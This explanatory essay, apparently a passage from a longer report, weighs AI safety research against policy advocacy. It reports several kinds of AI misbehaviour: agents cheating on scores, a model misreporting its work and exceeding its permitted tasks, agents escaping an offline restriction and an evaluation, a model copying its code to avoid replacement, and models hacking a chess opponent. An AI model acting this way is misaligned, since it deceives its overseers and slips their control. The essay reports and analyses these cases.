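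The $310,000, by contrast, leaves out other safety groups and any advocacy that isn't registered lobbying. ControlAI, for example, has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in four countries. Anthropic gave $20 million to start a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That is about 65 times the Action Fund's lobbying budget, though it isn't a yearly figure and not all of it will pay for lobbying. The comparison also omits election spending on the other side, such as the $65 million Meta planned to put into political committees in 2026.

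A fairer ratio would be much lower than 300, but the industry would probably still spend far more than safety groups. Under the logarithmic rule, the value of another dollar depends on how much safety groups already spend, not on the ratio. The industry's spending also matters if it makes safety groups less likely to win, or if companies respond to each new safety lobbyist by hiring several of their own.

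The shortage may be easing, at least for charities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in its main 2026 round, up from $34 million in 2025, and Tallinn's priorities for it include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches. The fund also supports research, and its published totals don't separate research from advocacy, so it is unclear how much of the increase went to advocacy.

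### What would happen without the donation

Even an accurate budget for each kind of work would show only who is paying now. It is harder to tell what would have happened without a particular grant, as Campos and Schiff illustrate with Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics said the grant helped OpenAI speed up AI development. Defenders replied that the company would have raised the money elsewhere, so the grant had little effect on the pace of AI development and may have bought some influence over safety.

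The same question applies to technical methods that companies want for their own products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety topic. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time it was standard practice. A donation that paid for one of these papers might have sped up the method's development in 2021, but probably changed very little in 2025.

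AI systems can now do some of this work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which agents built on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model tried to correct ten faults in other language models. The faults included deception, agreeing with users' mistakes to flatter them, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

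For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. An agent read the survey and the results so far, chose a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
2. A monitor checked the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
3. The agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
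4. A separate program scored the model on three to five public tests and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly declined.
5. The agent posted the result for the others to see, then tried again.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. If the original model scored 40 percent and the retrained one 70 percent, the method had closed half of the gap to a perfect score. The agents had to maximize the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if the method fails to improve the score on even one test, so it was harder to succeed by improving only on the easy tests.

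The leading method for each of the ten faults also beat the original model on a test that the agents never saw. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for closer study still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the faults in almost all of a separate set of simulated conversations.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction.

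An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working 6.4 hours each would cost about $130, while one researcher working a full eight hours would cost $1,200. The $130 excludes the cost of the graphics processors, the literature survey and building the tests.

The contest was also uneven because most of the people submitted only one idea and none could revise theirs after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the winner's quality. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and note that researchers at leading laboratories might have done better with more time and resources.

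In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on simulated conversations, while the version Anthropic released after its full safety training scored 72 percent. This suggests that a company could automate part of its own safety work, although the trial measured only the same ten faults.

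Monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, most often when an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a winning method. But the agents did not try hard to avoid detection, and one that tried harder might succeed.

The largest limit is that all ten faults already had tests. Chen and colleagues did not show that agents could find a fault nobody had thought of, or that the corrections would survive further extensive training. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why the approach may not extend to harder problems. Much alignment research involves vague questions whose answers people can't easily check. Automated researchers could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving developers confident in a dangerous system. This could happen even if the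 agents were not trying to deceive anyone.

The study weakens the case for donors to pay people to improve scores on existing safety tests. A company can do much of that work cheaply and often has a commercial reason to do it. If the company would have found the same method six months later, the donation only brings the method into use six months earlier. The donation is worth more if developers with little interest in safety would otherwise never look for the method, but then someone also has to persuade them to use it.

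Automation could also raise or lower the value of policy work. Suppose it raises the chance of finding a safety method in time from 40 to 80 percent (invented figures, like those in the earlier example). If safety needs both a method and its adoption, each percentage point added to the chance of adoption becomes twice as valuable. If either a method or a policy is enough alone, each point added to the policy's chance of success becomes only a third as valuable.

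Some technical work still looks hard to replace. Chen and colleagues expect people to choose or build the tests, and they call for ways to predict rare faults, turn a few examples of a new fault into a reliable test, and catch automated researchers that cheat. A charity could use cheap agents to work on any of these. But Anthropic's researchers also plan to make their agents better at detecting and correcting subtle faults, so a donor should ask what the charity would add, such as an independent check on the company's results.

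## What technical work and policy work have achieved

An independent check on a company's results lowers the risk only if the company acts on it or someone else can make the company act. In 2026 OpenAI abandoned a launch because of its own safety tests. California, New York and the White House have tried to require safety work by law, or at least to get companies to promise it.

### A model that OpenAI held back

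In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle complex tasks with little human help. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model sometimes misreported what it had done in internal tests and showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behavior than its predecessor. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe.

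Both accounts rely on a Wall Street Journal report that quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Neither gives a failure rate, so a reader can't tell whether the new model was slightly or much worse.

One improvement was that the model was less likely to stop before finishing a hard task, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". Jain said it was difficult to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its limits. This is the kind of conflict between alignment projects that Jha and colleagues described. OpenAI could measure the problem but had no fix ready for October, even though Anthropic's automated researchers had reduced deception in other models. OpenAI now plans to investigate the cause.

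The reason OpenAI acted is less clear. Without the tests, the company might not have noticed the problem before customers did. But a worrying result doesn't always stop a launch. OpenAI released an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, which Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, that model could find new security flaws and work out how to exploit them without human help.

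The difference may be partly commercial. A model that finds security flaws is useful to companies that want to repair them, but few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work. If so, safety and business pointed the same way, and the decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do when they conflict. (Giving up a planned launch isn't free, though.)

OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. On 20 September, one of its agents got around a restriction meant to keep it offline during training and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint, monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Earlier, other OpenAI agents had escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, which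 hosts AI models. The same test results might not have stopped a launch a year earlier, and it is impossible to know whether they would have stopped this one without the incidents.

The case still counts against the argument in *Against racing to AGI* that there is little to gain from learning that a system is dangerous if nobody can stop its release. OpenAI stopped the release itself, and the reasons Jain gave concerned the company's own standard, not a legal duty. But OpenAI can lower that standard whenever it likes, and its restraint doesn't bind its competitors. Since the company ran these tests itself, the case is also weak evidence about the value of donating to outside evaluators.

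### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day after the Journal's report, President Trump and executives of six leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Two accounts, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Business Standard's *US AI accord*, describe what each company promised to do:

- monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
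- have an internal team check that these controls work, and fix any problems;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them as well;
- make an independent committee of its board responsible for oversight.

The one-page accord is voluntary, and Trump called the approach "self-policing". Business Standard notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards themselves.

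An auditor who tested only how well GPT-6.1 Astra completed complex tasks would have reported an improvement, which shows why the audit method matters. Even an auditor who chose the right test could only report the result, because the accord isn't legally binding. The accord relies on the internal team and the board committee to make sure problems get fixed. This is weaker than the power to veto a release that Kroll and colleagues thought safety reviewers needed.

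The promise about hacking closely fits that summer's incidents, which probably shaped the accord more than any study did. The influence of campaigners is less clear. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, writes that calls for regulation were growing and that the White House "apparently went in the other direction". Campaigners may have won a promise from a president who opposes binding rules, or the accord may have given him and the companies a reason to say that no law was needed, in which case the pressure partly backfired. A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by early February 2027, and its recommendations may offer some evidence of which explanation is right.

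### California's second attempt

California had already tried to pass a much stricter law, SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. It would also have required them to be able to switch off any model they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill covered models that cost over $100 million and took 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A new state board would have set auditing standards.

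Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He also thought a law aimed only at large, expensive models could give people a false sense of security. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) instead attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections.

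The bill needed donations for governance research if the governor lacked evidence, or for more lobbying if the industry persuaded him. Later events give some support to both explanations.

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which published its report in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, had already introduced a successor, SB 53, in January. By September the bill was meant to carry out the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it that month. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), credits the group with recommending "sound principles". This is unusually direct evidence that research contributed to a law. But the governor had asked for the report, so the group, like Rasmussen's team and unlike many donor-funded researchers, already had a reader waiting for its work.

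The industry's influence is at least as well documented. *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. They raised the revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million a year, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. For the smallest company covered, the largest single fine therefore fell from 10 percent of a year's revenue to 0.2 percent. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, and several kinds of incident now count only if they cause actual harm.

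Three safety campaign groups, Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, formally sponsored the bill, and Anthropic supported it. The committee's analysis explains why legislators weakened the bill, but no comparable document shows what they would have done without the sponsors. Wiener had already written one AI safety bill, and Newsom had said when he vetoed it that California must adopt safety protocols. It is therefore unclear whether the campaign was decisive or only helped a law that would have passed anyway.

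### What SB 53 requires, and what it misses

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the results and how much outside evaluators took part. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it.

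The law lets each developer decide what counts as a dangerous ability and how to test for it, and requires the developer to describe its method in a framework. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, so the law probably changed little for them at first, but it makes it harder for them to stop quietly. A large developer must follow its own framework. It can still weaken the framework, but if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

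Technical research gave legislators reasons to pass this law, a benefit that a donor might not expect. The committee's analysis cites an experiment by Meinke and colleagues in which a model that was about to be replaced copied its own code to the computer intended for its successor. In another experiment it cites, models that were losing at chess tried to hack the opposing program. The analysis also describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialist training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. It acknowledges that experts disagree about how dangerous deceptive AI is, partly because the evidence is still limited. The law doesn't require developers to repeat any of these studies.

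The events at OpenAI show how narrow the duties are. Developers must summarize their risk assessments for the public when they make a model available to others, so canceling a release also removes that duty. If OpenAI keeps using GPT-6.1 Astra internally, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, but the summary is confidential.

The duty to report incidents is narrow as well. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it, undermines the developer's controls, and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. On a plain reading, OpenAI may not have had to report the agent that contacted a chatbot, although it did disclose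 the incident. The break-in at Hugging Face may also fall outside the definition. Some of this narrowness comes from changes that legislators made for the bill's opponents. As a result, donors who paid for the campaign got a law that might not cover the most prominent AI incidents of the following year.

It is too early to measure whether the law has changed anyone's behavior. Wiener said so himself in February 2026, and the state's first public summary of incident reports isn't due until 2027.

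He also predicted that outside audits might return under the next governor, but they returned sooner. Later in 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of auditors and sets standards for their independence. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, an author of one of the bills, saying that industry can't be expected to "grade its own homework". Varona's (2026) *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* reports that the state published recommendations for further legislation in November, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers.

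This fits Dickens's view that weak laws tend to lead to stronger ones but doesn't confirm it, because the incidents of 2026 would have given legislators a reason to act even if SB 53 had never passed.

### New York follows California

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Borden Ladner Gervais' *New York Enacts A New AI Transparency Law* (2026). The version that Governor Kathy Hochul and legislative leaders agreed on covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

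The act is more specific about testing than SB 53. A developer must describe in detail how it tests for several dangers, including whether a model could evade its developer's control or help create another advanced model. The description must be precise enough for others to tell whether the developer followed it. Developers still choose the tests, but they must have some to comply, and tests of whether a model can evade control are the kind that technical safety researchers produce.

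The revenue threshold is the clearest sign of outside influence on the act. Hochul negotiated it to match the one in California, which legislators there had raised to satisfy the bill's opponents. A concession the industry won in California therefore spread to New York. Advocates could benefit in the same way, since other states can copy a strong clause from one state's law. Donors may therefore underestimate both the good and the harm a campaign did if they count only its effect on the law it targeted.

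StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal for a stricter state law that would give regulators more power to scrutinize how companies develop models, require audits by state-licensed auditors, and possibly limit companies' computing power. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that conflict with his priorities. New York passed the RAISE Act a few days later anyway, but donors to state campaigns still have to allow for the chance that the federal government will override the result.

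These laws make companies publish their plans, report accidents and leave whistleblowers alone, which legislators could require without agreeing on how to measure danger. The laws don't set a score that a model must reach before release, and it would be hard to write one into law while experts still disagree about the tests. OpenAI had such a standard for GPT-6.1 Astra, but it applied only to OpenAI. If safety needs both a method and its adoption, as in the earlier example, paying for better tests would make the next audit law more valuable.

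### What a dollar buys

A donor who wants to compare a test with a law would like to know how much each reduces the risk per dollar. In September 2025, Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked whether anybody publishes such estimates for AI safety charities. Dickens replied that nobody could do it with anything like GiveWell's rigor. Rough estimates were possible, but they would depend on made-up inputs that readers would dispute, and changing those inputs would radically change the results. He still thought people should make more of them. (Nuño Sempere had built some in 2021.)

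Other replies gave more practical reasons. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had worked at GiveWell, pointed out that GiveWell can rely on studies that take years, including one that she said took about eight. In that time, a line of AI safety research can become popular and then fall out of favor. A group that works with one political party can also lose most of its value after an election. Austin Chen of Manifund thought that people in a small field were reluctant to criticize one another in public. He added that large funders have little reason to publish their analyses, since they get their money whether or not they publish.

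Manifund did publish one estimate a few days later. Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, chose videos because their costs and audiences are easy to find. They counted the minutes people spent watching each channel, then multiplied by three weights:

- the importance of the audience, where an average person counts as 1;
- how well the videos convey an important message, compared with those of Robert Miles, a well-known AI safety YouTuber;
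- how closely the message matches the one the donor wants to spread, from −1 to 1.

Good channels produced about 150 to 300 weighted minutes per dollar. For comparison, a dollar would buy an estimated 8 minutes of YouTube advertising, or 10 minutes of a person's time at the world's average income.

Much of that gap comes from the weights. By their estimates, Miles's channel cost about $1 million and people watched it for 31.6 million minutes, or about 32 minutes per dollar. Even without weights, that is four times as good as advertising. But they gave his audience a weight of 12, which raises the figure to about 380 before the other two weights are applied. Their evidence was that everyone they surveyed named Miles first, and that three people said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. The weight could easily be too low if those three are doing valuable research, or much too high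 if they would have joined the field anyway.

Trazzi, who makes videos, objected that the estimate for his short clips was wrong by an order of magnitude. His corrections raised his score from 18 weighted minutes per dollar to 389. Abramovitch accepted that some of the data might be wrong but insisted on counting 13 weeks of Trazzi's time, or $26,000, where Trazzi had counted four weeks, or $8,000. With Trazzi's figures for viewing and Abramovitch's for cost, the score would be about 120.

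Abramovitch and Austin acknowledge that their figures are averages, not marginal values. Others may use such figures less carefully. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* cites about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar in its case for training 20 new creators, but the fellowship would have to be unusually good at choosing beginners for them to do as well as established channels.

*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, a reply by Trazzi, argued that minutes were the wrong measure if the aim is to make people act. A video by Siliconversations, a small channel, urged viewers to email their representatives about AI risk and led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. Trazzi believed, from conversations with the people involved, that a more polished video with 1.4 million views had produced far fewer emails. He admitted that counting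 emails would undervalue videos that start someone on a career change, which might take years.

Estimates for research have the same limitation. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) evaluated a research prize and two conference events by the number of "quality-adjusted research years" they would produce. This measure is reasonable for comparing one event with another, but a donor can't use it to choose between funding an event and funding a lobbyist, because a year of research has no fixed value in reduced risk.

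Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $10,000 video produces 2,000 emails supporting the whistleblower law from the earlier example, which would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If the emails raise the law's chance of passing by 0.01 percentage points, the video averts a tenth of a microdoom, at $100,000 per microdoom. If they raise it by a full percentage point, the price is $1,000 per microdoom. A donor can't tell from the number of views or emails which price is closer to the truth.

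Neel Nanda, another participant in Trazzi's thread, proposed that evaluators state their assumptions first, then estimate what an extra million dollars would do if those assumptions were true. Donors who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive, or whether governments will act, could then use the estimate that matches their beliefs. As of April 2026, Manifund had no further analyses of this kind planned, though Chen said that grantmaking.ai was looking for people to produce them.
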